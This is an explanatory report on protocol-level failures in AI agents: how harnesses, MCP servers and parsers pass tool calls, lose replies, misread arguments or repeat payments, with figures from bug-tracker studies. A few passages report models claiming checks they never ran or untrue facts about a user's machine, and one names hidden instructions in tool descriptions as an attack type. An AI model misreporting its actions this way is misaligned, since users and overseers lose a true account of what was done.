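# Protocol-level failures between AI models, agent harnesses and tools

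## How an agent passes work to its tools

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the model's requests. The model itself only produces text. To pay a bill or edit a file, it writes a structured request called a tool call. Other programs act on the call and send the model a text report of what happened. Protocol-level failures occur in this exchange. For example, a program might alter the call on its way, a reply might get lost, or a second attempt might repeat a payment that had already gone through. These failures can occur even when the model has reasoned correctly and each program does what its programmers intended.

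The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the model's prompt, runs the tool calls, returns the results and decides when to stop. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model by name. Some tools, such as a command that lists files, run on the same machine as the harness. Others belong to a server, a separate program that receives the call and often passes the work to another system, such as a bank's. The model provider runs some tools on its machines instead of leaving them to the developer's harness, as with web search in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

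An agent of this sort is one kind of compound AI system. Databricks, following a definition from Berkeley, describes such a system as one that combines multiple interacting components to do an AI task. The Berkeley essay, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), argued that the best results were increasingly coming from such systems rather than from single models.

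### One call from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to pay invoice INV-2041, which is for 1,250 euros. The agent has a tool named `pay_invoice`, which runs on a payments server and moves money out of the company's account.

Before the model can call the tool, it needs to have a definition of it in its prompt. Many agents get their definitions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, a definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments and their types:

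```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay a supplier's invoice",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "In euros" }
    },
    "required": ["invoice_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

A tool's contract is everything its interface promises: arguments, preconditions, effects and the meaning of its replies. The schema captures a fairly small part of it. A program can check that `amount` is a number, but only two words of English indicate that the number is in euros and not cents, and nothing here covers what happens if someone calls the tool twice for one invoice.

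The harness then translates the definition into the format the model's provider expects. The field that holds the schema is named `inputSchema` in MCP, `input_schema` in Anthropic's interface, and `parameters` in OpenAI's. Tool names can change too. In the tool list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a forecast tool from an MCP server appears as `mcp__weather__get-forecast` (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The prefix distinguishes tools from different servers, and the harness has to map the longer name back to the right server and tool.

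With the definition and the clerk's instruction in its prompt, the model generates its output and asks for the payment. Under the interface that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents, the response contains a block like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_A1",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "input": { "invoice_id": "INV-2041", "amount": 1250 }
}
```

The block is only a request, so no money has moved yet. Its `id` links the eventual result to the request. OpenAI's equivalent uses a field named `call_id` and encodes the arguments as a string of JSON, the text format used in these examples, so a harness has to parse the message first and then the arguments.

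The harness now reads the block, finds the tool and, if its rules demand it, asks a person for permission. If the person refuses, the call goes no further. Otherwise the harness dispatches the call to the payments server. In MCP this means a `tools/call` request, which looks as follows without the metadata that every request must also carry:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
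  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-2041", "amount": 1250 }
  }
}
```

The request number, 17, matches this request to the server's response, while `toolu_A1` matches the model's call to the result the model will read. The harness has to record which request number belongs to which call. Neither identifier refers to the payment itself. MCP forbids a sender to reuse a request number, so if the harness sends the same payment again, the second request has a different number. A server that checked only these numbers could not distinguish a repeated request from a new instruction to pay.

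The server reads the request and asks the bank to transfer the money. The transfer is the call's effect, meaning the change that it makes in the world outside the agent. By this point the model provider's interface, the harness and the payments server have each handled the figure 1250 and written it out for the next program. Each such step, at which one side writes the call out and the other reads it in, is a hop. Then the reply travels back:

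```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Paid. Reference P-883." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness matches the 17, takes out the text and repackages it under the model's identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_A1",
  "content": "Paid. Reference P-883."
}
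```

The harness adds this tool result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may ask for another call, and a single instruction from a user can lead to hundreds. In this example, the model writes that it has paid the invoice, and the loop ends because the message contains no tool call. Bolin points out that an agent's main output is often the changes made by its tool calls rather than its closing message. The basic loop doesn't check the message the clerk reads against the payment the supplier receives.

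An MCP server reports errors in two ways. If the request names an unknown tool or has the wrong structure, the server returns a protocol error. If the tool itself fails, for example because the bank rejected the transfer, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The specification recommends that harnesses pass tool errors on to the model and allows them to pass on protocol errors too. In the base specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), `"resultType": "complete"` indicates that the request completed successfully. The standard's own example of a failed call has that value next to `"isError": true`, because the server answered the request even though the tool failed.

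### What the harness decides

In the cycle above, the model made one choice, to call `pay_invoice` with two values. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count the rest as harness decisions in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*: building the context, invoking tools, parsing, retrying, summarising and stopping. These decisions matter enough that one model scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another.

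Building the context means selecting what goes into each prompt. Codex inserts its permission rules, the user's standing instructions and the current working directory before the user's message. The harness also trims tool results that are too long. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that cutting off the end of a command's output loses the lines that show success or failure, so the harness it describes condenses the middle. If the end were cut off, an agent paying a batch of invoices would miss a final line that read "batch rejected".

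Parsing turns the model's output into an action, but the output does not always specify a single action. Amazon Science describes an editing tool that replaces one piece of text with another. The model means to change a particular line of a program, but the same text occurs in several places, and a naive harness changes all of them. Amazon Science's remedy is to refuse the ambiguous edit and ask the model for more surrounding text. After a successful edit, its harness returns a list of the exact changes instead of just "edit succeeded", so that the model knows what changed. Amazon Science calls the general problem the intent-execution gap and stresses that it runs both ways, since the harness can misread what the model intended and the model can misjudge what the harness did.

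A harness can resend a failed tool call itself, or it can return the error to the model as a tool result and let the model decide what to do next. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude models that receive an error for an invalid call will try two or three corrected versions before apologising to the user.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, so long conversations have to be summarised. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list, a step known as compaction. The reference P-883 may not survive this step. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's account of its hosted agents, warns that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need, and that removed messages can be recovered only if the system has stored them elsewhere. The same account shows that decisions about managing context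 can become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled, so the engineers made the harness reset the context. The resets became useless with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this habit.

Under the simplest stopping rule, used in the example, the loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. A harness can also limit the number of steps or require a check before the loop ends. AI Engineer's *Harness engineering* describes how a developer's script can block a task from being marked complete in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. However, some script crashes and timeouts do not block completion, so a check that never finished can look much like one that passed. The guide recommends requiring an explicit pass.

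### Three places that hold state

The model's context, the harness's records and the outside system each hold facts about INV-2041. These three change at different times, even when everything works.

| Moment | Model's context | Harness's records | Payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has written the call | Call, no result | Call awaiting dispatch | Unpaid |
| The server has just paid | Call, no result | Request 17 open | Paid |
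| The reply has reached the harness | Call, no result | Request 17 answered | Paid |
| The harness has added the result | Call and result | Request 17 closed | Paid |

If the process stops at the step in the second row, the money has already been sent, but neither the model nor the harness has a record of it. This is called an unknown outcome.

The model depends entirely on the other two places. Zhang and colleagues describe this using control theory notation, where $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$, including its context and any persistent memory. The model draws its next action from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $c$ is the harness's function for building the context. The model never has access to $s_t$ itself, and it keeps no memory between steps except what the harness puts back into the context.

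The harness's records can be much fuller than the context. In Anthropic's hosted agents, a log outside the harness holds every event of a session, so a new harness process can read it after a crash and continue from the last entry. Even a complete log of the conversation may not be enough because, as AI Engineer notes, a transcript can preserve everything the model wrote and still omit a call the harness was about to send. Restoring the agent's files or memory also doesn't change whether the supplier has the money, which is a fact about the payments system.

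### What MCP standardises

MCP specifies the format of the messages a harness and a server exchange to list tools, describe their arguments, call them, and return results or errors. It builds on JSON-RPC, an older, general format for requests and responses. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent application a host, which runs one client for each server it connects to. The full conversation stays with the host, so the payments server in the example receives an invoice number and an amount but never the clerk's instruction. The server therefore cannot detect that the agent has picked the wrong invoice.

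The standard does not prescribe how the harness builds prompts or what the user's screen looks like. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Servers can attach hints about a tool's behaviour, but clients must distrust these hints unless they trust the server.

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026, and the roadmap of Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the next for 30 March 2027. The announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The main change in the July revision is the removal of sessions. Previously, client and server began with a handshake, and the server could keep information tied to the connection. Now each request is independent. A server that needs continuity, for a shopping basket for instance, returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the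 model has to copy into its later calls. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, the handle may be lost if the model's context is summarized between calls.

Another change could lead to duplicate payments. Under the November 2025 revision, a client that lost its connection while waiting for a reply could reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the new revision removes this feature, so a broken response stream loses the request in progress and the client must issue it again under a new number. This simplification is sensible for a weather forecast, but with `pay_invoice` the server may receive the instruction twice, and whether the supplier gets paid twice depends on how the author built the tool.

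The format of results is also still unsettled. A server may return an answer as both text and structured data in the same reply. According to the roadmap, this has confused developers and led to diverging implementations, and the maintainers plan to redesign the result format.

### When the caller is a model

A tool call is structured like a remote procedure call, in which one program runs a function on another machine. Both use named operations, typed arguments and numbered requests. They also share a basic problem: a caller that receives no response cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost. AI Engineer's guide also adopts the usual remote procedure call practice of giving each intended effect, such as one payment of one invoice, an identifier that stays the same across retries.

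Ordinary client code fails when it lacks an argument, but a model may make one up. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude may call the tool with New York as the location. That call satisfies the schema even though nobody provided the value. Anthropic's documentation adds that its Opus models are much more likely to ask the user for the missing location.

Models also retry differently from ordinary code, which typically sends the same request again because it still has it in memory. A model writes its request afresh each time, so when it retries a payment it may round the amount, split the payment in two or use a different tool. A server that compares requests will treat the new version as a new instruction. MCP encourages such changes, since its tool errors are meant to help models "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". This is useful after a mistyped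 date but dangerous after a payment that went through without a reply. If the harness crashes after saving the model's call, its replacement can check whether that call may still run and dispatch it with the same arguments. If it crashes before saving the call, the replacement has to ask the model again, and the model may choose differently.

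## What counts as a protocol-level failure

A protocol-level failure is one in which the parts of an agent system hold or act on conflicting information about what the model asked for, what the tools did or what is now true, so inspecting any one part alone does not explain the failure. The parts are the model, the harness, the tools and their servers, and the outside systems those servers act on.

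The payment of invoice INV-2041 can fail in any of the three ways. The model requests a payment of 1,250 euros, but the payments server treats the number as cents and sends 12.50 euros. Or the server pays in full, but its reply is lost, so the harness records a failed call. Or the payment and the reply both go through, but the bank reverses the transfer that evening, while the model's context still contains the line "Paid".

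A protocol-level failure is a wrong outcome that no single part's code, logs or output is enough to explain. For example, the clerk has a confirmation but the supplier has not received the money. A brief disagreement between parts does not count, since the model's context lags harmlessly behind the payments system for a moment in any normal payment.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an interaction failure as a mismatch between the agent's state and the environment's state, for agents that operate programs through the screen. In one case, a user told a desktop agent to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the message and clicked where it saw the send button, but its own transparent status window lay on top. The operating system delivered the click to that window, and the message never went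 out.

Other definitions start from one side of the exchange. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) defines a harness bug as a user-reported problem with the machinery specific to agents, such as tool invocation or memory, whether or not the model contributed to it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classifies failures as they appear at the client. It divides them into timing failures, where a result comes late or never, and content failures, where the result arrives but is wrong or unusable. It also separates faults that recur on every call from those that clear up by themselves or come in bursts. These categories cover replies well but leave out calls that are altered on the way to the tool.

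### Planning errors, tool defects and attacks

If the model pays INV-2014 because it misread the clerk's instruction, there is no mismatch between the components, since the model requested payment of that invoice and the server paid it. The model's output explains the outcome, so this is a planning error. The difference between a planning error and a protocol-level failure can be hard to see in a trajectory. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by whether they appear in the trajectory under reasoning, control flow or action. Its action group includes both tool choices that contradict the model's own reasoning and failures to execute the chosen action.

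Protocol-level failures and model errors can look the same on screen, so telling them apart requires comparing what the model wrote with what the harness ran. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for agents that use computers, made that comparison. In one case, a harness turned a model's correct request to scroll down into a scroll up. In another, the model itself made the error by describing a triple-click and then emitting a double-click.

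A defect inside a tool shows up without any agent. If the payments server adds the wrong tax to every invoice, a test of the server alone will reproduce the fault. If the server instead fails to pay but replies "Paid", its code explains why no money moved, but the clerk's confirmation also depends on the reply and on what the model did with it.

An attack sometimes differs from an accident only in its origin. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for agents that use MCP, puts faults into three groups: execution faults such as a timeout or a renamed field, bad data that arrives without an error code, and adversarial content such as hidden instructions in a tool's description. It classes an outdated value as bad data and a fabricated fact as adversarial content, but the model may receive the same well-formed, false reply in both cases. This report covers only accidents.

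### Two hard cases

In issue 3037 on the public tracker of Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, the model wrote a Git commit message with some words in backticks. The harness passed the message to Git through the shell, which treats text in backticks as a command. The shell tried to run those words and dropped them from the message.

This case counts as a protocol-level failure, even though the defect is in the harness and proper escaping there would prevent it. The words went missing through a combination of the harness code, the backticks in this message and the shell's grammar. A message without backticks would have gone through intact. The model's version of the message now differs from the repository's, and no error was reported.

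The answer depends on the tool's contract. Here the argument was a commit message, which can validly contain backticks. If the argument had been a complete shell command, the model would have had to escape the backticks, and its output alone would explain the failure.

In issue 668 of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the model called the tool `ask_question` without the required argument `coworker`. The harness set the argument to `None`, Python's marker for "no value", and ran the tool, which tried to read the value as text. The user got the message `'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'`.

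This case also counts, though less obviously. The model's omission does not explain why the user saw an error about `startswith` instead of one about a missing coworker. The harness made the incomplete request look complete, and the tool's code then crashed on a value that its contract ruled out. If the harness had refused the call and named the missing argument, no part of the system would have treated the question as sent, and the failure would have been an ordinary model error that the model could correct on its next turn.

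### The study of agent-reactive bugs

Both issues come from the sample in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026). The paper defines an agent-reactive bug as one that appears only when the model behaves in a particular way, not necessarily wrongly, and the harness's handling of that behaviour causes a failure the user sees.

The researchers collected all 32,373 issues that users had opened up to April 2026 in four open-source projects: the command-line agents Codex and Gemini-CLI, and the frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions and similar posts, which left 18,161 bug reports, and then removed reports whose steps never reached a model call, which left 11,288. To have enough context to judge, the researchers kept only the 3,037 issues with sufficient discussion or a linked code change.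 Two of them read these issues and found that 255 depended on a specific response from the model.

The 8.4% is a share of well-discussed bug reports that involve a model call, not of all bugs or all calls. To count as sufficiently discussed, an issue needed a linked code change and at least three commenters besides the reporter in LangChain, but only one in CrewAI. The two annotators piloted 5% of the pool together and then divided the rest, so most issues had a single reader unless that reader was unsure.

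Chen and colleagues sort the 255 bugs by what the user saw:

- **Silent errors (108).** The agent seems to run normally and gives a fluent but wrong result. In one Codex issue, the agent listed checks it had made in a browser's developer tools, though the harness had no record of any such call.
- **Crashes (71).** The session ends or becomes unusable. In one Gemini-CLI case the program stayed open but answered every further prompt with the same error.
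- **Displayed errors (34).** The session continues, but a raw error message appears in place of a normal reply, as in CrewAI issue 668.
- **Retry loops (33).** The agent repeats the same or an equivalent action without progress, for instance an edit whose search text does not occur in the file.
- **Hangs (9).** The agent stops responding or appears to be working indefinitely.

Silent errors are the largest group even though the sample consists of failures that somebody noticed and reported. Their true share is probably higher.

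A second classification covers what the model did to trigger the bug. The table lists the eight triggering behaviours, each with the symptom that most often followed.

| What the model did | Bugs | Most frequent symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a task instruction while writing well-formed output | 62 + 5 = 67 | Silent error (54) |
| Gave a tool argument an unexpected value or type | 62 | Crash, retry loop (19 each) |
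| Broke the message template that the harness's parser expects | 49 | Crash (21) |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not coordinate, end or recover from | 23 | Crash (13) |
| Claimed something that was untrue of the user's machine | 20 | Silent error (18) |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | Displayed error (5) |
| Ran into the context limit through long messages or tool results | 11 | Crash (6) |
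| Used a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | Crash (6) |

In the first row, the 62 are cases where the agent kept running (54 silent errors and 8 retry loops), and the 5 are crashes, displayed errors and a hang. A model that ignores an instruction or invents a result can still write text in the right format, so the harness raises no error. Most of the other behaviours break a rule that the harness depends on, and the symptom depends on how the harness reacts.

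Only some of the 255 bugs are protocol-level failures as defined here. Some of the ignored instructions are model errors, because the harness passed the instruction on correctly and the model's output is enough to explain the failure. Others do meet the definition. In one Codex issue, the harness started a helper agent by copying the main agent's conversation and adding a note that the next message was the helper's own task. The helper carried on as if it were the main agent and started helpers itself. The study also misses some protocol-level failures, because it leaves out those that do not depend on what the model wrote, such as a payment reply lost on the network.

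### The same behaviour in different harnesses

The 62 bugs with unexpected argument values show how far the symptom depends on the harness:

| Project | Silent error | Crash | Displayed error | Retry loop | Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-CLI | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues trace the pattern to the design of each framework's error handling. LangChain's wrappers often let the underlying Python error through, which ends the run. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, which can lead to a loop. CrewAI often shows the raw error as the tool's output.

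That explanation is plausible, but the table isn't a controlled comparison. The numbers are small, and the projects have different users and run different models. LangChain and CrewAI users connect many different models, which may also be why the two frameworks account for 39 of the 49 template conflicts. Codex and Gemini-CLI normally run with their own makers' models, and each company may have designed its tool and models around similar formats.

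*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, with the same model and task under different harnesses. In two attempts at one task, the model ran a script in the image editor GIMP that never closed the program, and a time limit determined whether the run was recoverable. In the first, the harness had no default time limit for shell commands and the model had set none, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without an output file. In the other, the call hit a 300-second limit and returned a timeout to the model, which then worked out that the script had not quit GIMP, found that the image already existed, and checked it.

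### What the other studies count

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines an MCP fault as a defect that makes a server violate its obligations under the protocol or its schemas. The researchers confirmed 837 such faults from GitHub discussions and sorted them into 11 categories, 27 subcategories and 73 specific types. Tool faults were the largest category (23.2%), ahead of data and schema faults (17.6%). The researchers deliberately picked repositories with many fault reports and warn that their counts do not estimate how common each fault is.

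They also surveyed 55 developers. They write in their summary that respondents had encountered 20 of the 27 subcategories on average, but their results imply about 12, since an average of 44% of respondents had encountered each one. Part of the taxonomy is out of date because the data are from September 2025 and several fault types concern the opening handshake, which MCP dropped in July 2026.

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) include a broader range of faults in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. They assigned 419 labels to 407 closed issues from projects that use MCP's Python kit, as some issues got more than one. Three categories are of similar size: the server's own setting (27.5%), its configuration with tools (31.7%) and its configuration with the host application (28.6%). Documentation and general programming errors make up the rest. The study counts faults that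 can occur without a disagreement between running programs, such as a missing software package or a wrong variable name in a sample configuration.

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues classified 3,864 closed bugs in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They placed 37.6% in the layer that handles tools and outside interfaces and 25.0% in command execution, and attributed 10.0% to the model's logic or behaviour. They inferred these locations from the bug reports and did not reproduce the bugs. The 10.0% is probably too low, because the researchers generally counted a model's inaccuracy as a bug only if it was consistent, and because users tend to report what blocks their work but tolerate or correct a poor answer.

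| Study | What one unit is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A well-discussed issue that depends on a model response | Failures independent of the model's response |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | A discussion that confirms a server fault | Clients, hosts, build and environment errors |
| Taraghi and colleagues | A fault label on a closed issue | Open issues, projects without the Python kit |
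| Zhang and colleagues (coding tools) | A closed bug report | Open issues, most one-off model inaccuracies |

The 23.2%, 31.7% and 37.6% figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared as estimates of how often tools are to blame. A missing package falls outside the first study, inside the second, and under installation or configuration in the third. The samples also overlap, since two of the studies draw on the Codex and Gemini-CLI trackers, and one report could appear in both under different labels. Most importantly, none of the four studies counts successful calls, so they can show how reported problems break down but can't give a failure rate.

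The screen-agent study counts failures differently. Shao and colleagues confirmed 99 defects from issue reports, then looked for each one in the other 39 applications in their sample and counted every reproduction. This brought the total to 335, in 11 patterns. The method is a good way to find out whether a defect recurs, but it gives recurring defects more weight than a count of reports would. More than one type of defect appeared in 90% of the applications. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without any signal that would stop the run.

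### Is the category empty?

A sceptic can argue that each of these failures really belongs to the model or the harness, and that people call it "protocol-level" only because they haven't finished diagnosing it. Taraghi and colleagues quote a maintainer who took this view. After a model changed one character in a home device's identifier and the call failed, the maintainer replied, "This is a prompt/model issue."

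Some figures also support the sceptic. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) coded 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub by their source. They attributed 618 to the agent and 568 to outside conditions such as a broken interface. Only 10 (0.8%) were mixed.

That number depends a good deal on the method. Before anyone assigned a source, a language model split each report into episodes with one fault each, and people checked the boundaries. Li and colleagues' own example of an interaction, a malformed tool response that the agent fails to validate, can therefore be counted as two episodes, one for the tool and one for the agent. The coding rules also reserve the mixed label for cases where both sides materially contribute or where the evidence points to no dominant source. The count shows that readers can usually identify a main source from a report, but that source may be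 only part of the explanation.

CrewAI issue 668 shows why blaming one part can be arbitrary. The failure would not have happened if the model had always supplied the argument, if the harness had refused incomplete calls, or if the tool had checked for `None`. Which part was responsible depends on the contract between them, and often nobody has written down the relevant clause. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) tried to write down such a contract after building one desktop harness, testing ten others by hand and studying open-source ones. The resulting catalogue has 83 clauses that should always hold, 15 of which are still marked as open. On the paper's 30-item checklist, Joshi's own harness met 11 items and failed 14, and 5 were untested.

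Experiments that swap models and harnesses give more direct evidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models under each of four harnesses and measured how often a run ended normally with a result that the evaluator could read. If $v_{m,h}$ is that percentage for model $m$ in harness $h$, and a dot stands for an average over all models or all harnesses, the interaction residual is

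$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}$$

Suppose model A finishes 90% of its runs in harness 1 and 60% in harness 2, while model B does the reverse. Both models and both harnesses average 75%. The residual for A in harness 1 is 90 − 75 − 75 + 75, or 15 points, all due to the pairing. If the separate effects of model and harness simply added up, the residuals would be near zero. The researchers found pairings that departed from the averages, and the departures changed sign from one benchmark to another.

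This is evidence that some failures depend on the combination of model and harness, but it doesn't show how many are protocol-level. A model may do badly in a harness because the prompt style doesn't suit it, even if the two agree on every call. Scores close to 100% can also produce residuals, because they leave no room for the advantages of a better model and a better harness to add up.

The sceptic is right that as people write down more of the contract, more of these cases become ordinary bugs with an owner. Once the contract requires a harness to reject incomplete calls, a repeat of issue 668 is a bug in the harness. But some protocol-level failures will remain. If the payments server makes a payment but the network drops its reply, the harness can wait as long as its rules require and then report a timeout. The server's log then has a completed payment and the harness's log has an unanswered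 call, though neither program has a defect.

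## Calls that are malformed, misread or altered on the way

A call can go wrong before the tool has done anything. A malformed call violates the tool's schema, for example by giving `pay_invoice` the amount `"1,250 euros"` where it requires a number. A misread call fits the schema, but the tool interprets it differently than the model intended, for example by treating 1250 as cents when the model meant euros. An altered call was correct when the model wrote it, but a program changed it before it reached the tool. Schema validation is meant to catch malformed calls, but misread calls pass it, and altered calls usually do too.

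### Malformed calls

To validate a call, the harness or server parses the arguments as JSON and checks them against the schema. Every required argument must be present, each argument must have its declared type, and any value restricted to a fixed list must be on that list. If a check fails, the harness or server rejects the call and returns an error, and the model can try again.

Recent models seldom fail these checks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models on 300 agent tasks, and the tool schemas rejected 3.3% of all calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rejection rate, at 1.1%. Each rejection produces an explicit error.

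Constrained decoding prevents most of the rest. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The serving software turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, rules out the tokens that would break it. If the schema requires `amount` to be a number, for example, the model can't open a quotation mark after `"amount":`. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Claude might write `"two"` or `"2"` without the constraint, but always writes `2` with it. According to OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide, the company's older JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it follows the schema.

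Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists several gaps in the guarantee. The grammar doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values or the length of a string, so a company that wants to cap payments at 5,000 euros has to check the amount in its own code. A value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization, and a reply that reaches its token limit may stop partway through the call. A request can include at most 20 strict tools.

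Better-formed calls may not be more useful. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested a model with the same tool contracts written as prose, as schemas, and as schemas with detailed error messages. With either kind of schema, the average number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, and valid calls that failed when run fell from 0.54 to zero. However, valid calls that did nothing useful for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total number of bad calls therefore barely changed, from 6.86 with prose to 6.75 with schemas, and the model completed no task in any condition.

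This pilot used eight tasks and one compressed model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models people normally use as agents. Since the model never succeeded, the pilot can't show whether schemas help a model that can do the tasks.

Constraining the decoder's output can itself cause errors in small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every call was valid whether the prompt asked for JSON or the decoder enforced the same format, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's duration. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180, which a calendar would have accepted.

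Constrained decoding may make no difference for models that already write valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding it changed the accuracy of its Llama and Mistral models by 0.0 percentage points. It can help when a model calls the wrong function. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B programming problems and a tool named `run_tests`. In 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to be writing. Constrained decoding made those calls impossible, and the number of solved problems rose from 44 to 61.

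### Parsers that lose calls

Many models write their tool calls as marked-up text. The serving software builds the prompt from a template, then uses a parser to find the calls in the reply and convert them into structured calls. Formats differ even within a family of models. In *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, Qwen 2.5-Coder put its calls in the ordinary message text, while Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes encoded the arguments as JSON twice. The system's parser tries four methods in turn. The last adds missing closing brackets to a call that was cut off, which is risky because an incomplete argument can then look complete.

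Wang and Sang measured the effect of a mismatch by running Qwen2.5-Coder-7B first with the settings documented for its model family, then with a template and parser made for this particular model. Its score on one part of a standard function-calling benchmark rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

The lost calls left no error. The server reported success and returned an empty list of calls, as if the model had decided not to use a tool. The researchers replayed 4,254 replies and found that the parser had accepted every one it should have. The template and the parser each followed their own rules, but those rules conflicted, which makes this a clear protocol-level failure. Recovering the calls doesn't guarantee better results. On 115 customer-service tasks, the repair raised executed calls from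 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, an increase that could be due to chance.

The same model can therefore behave differently depending on who hosts it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells how an engineer ran Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid calls. The first run on vLLM produced 218, for three reasons:

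- vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's turn begins, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into lists, and the template pasted the printed form of the list into the prompt.
- The parser expected call identifiers like `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded the call.

After repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls but still made more than 300 invalid ones, some for tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding. The company published its test because the model's performance is "inconsistent across API vendors", according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*.

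These problems continue with newer software. In a pilot for *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), the serving program llama.cpp failed to parse Llama-3.1-8B's calls in 34 of 85 requests. In another case from the same study, Qwen3-32B was writing a file path that contained a rare character. At that character, the model's most likely next token was a special marker that opens a new turn. One serving program let the model write the marker, which broke off the call, and the agent treated the fragment as its final answer. In llama.cpp, the grammar ruled out the marker and kept the call well-formed, but the path was missing a character. After the first program's developers excluded such markers inside calls, the model wrote the correct path on this request.

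### Valid calls that change their meaning

Schema drift happens when a tool's interface changes while callers still rely on the old version. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) models drift as a combination of three changes, written

$$\Delta = \delta_c \circ \delta_s \circ \delta_d$$

Here $\delta_d$ edits the tool's description, $\delta_s$ edits its schema (for instance, by renaming an argument), and $\delta_c$ changes which other tools the model can see. The tool itself works as before. If `amount` becomes `total` and the model still writes `amount`, validation will normally catch the mistake.

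The failure is worse when a call stays valid but the tool behaves differently. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an example from two official versions of GitHub's MCP server, which both accept a `create_repository` call containing only a name. Version 1.4 makes the new repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. A model that has read the 1.4 definition can correctly leave out the `private` argument when it wants a private repository. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for a person's approval, the same call creates a public repository.

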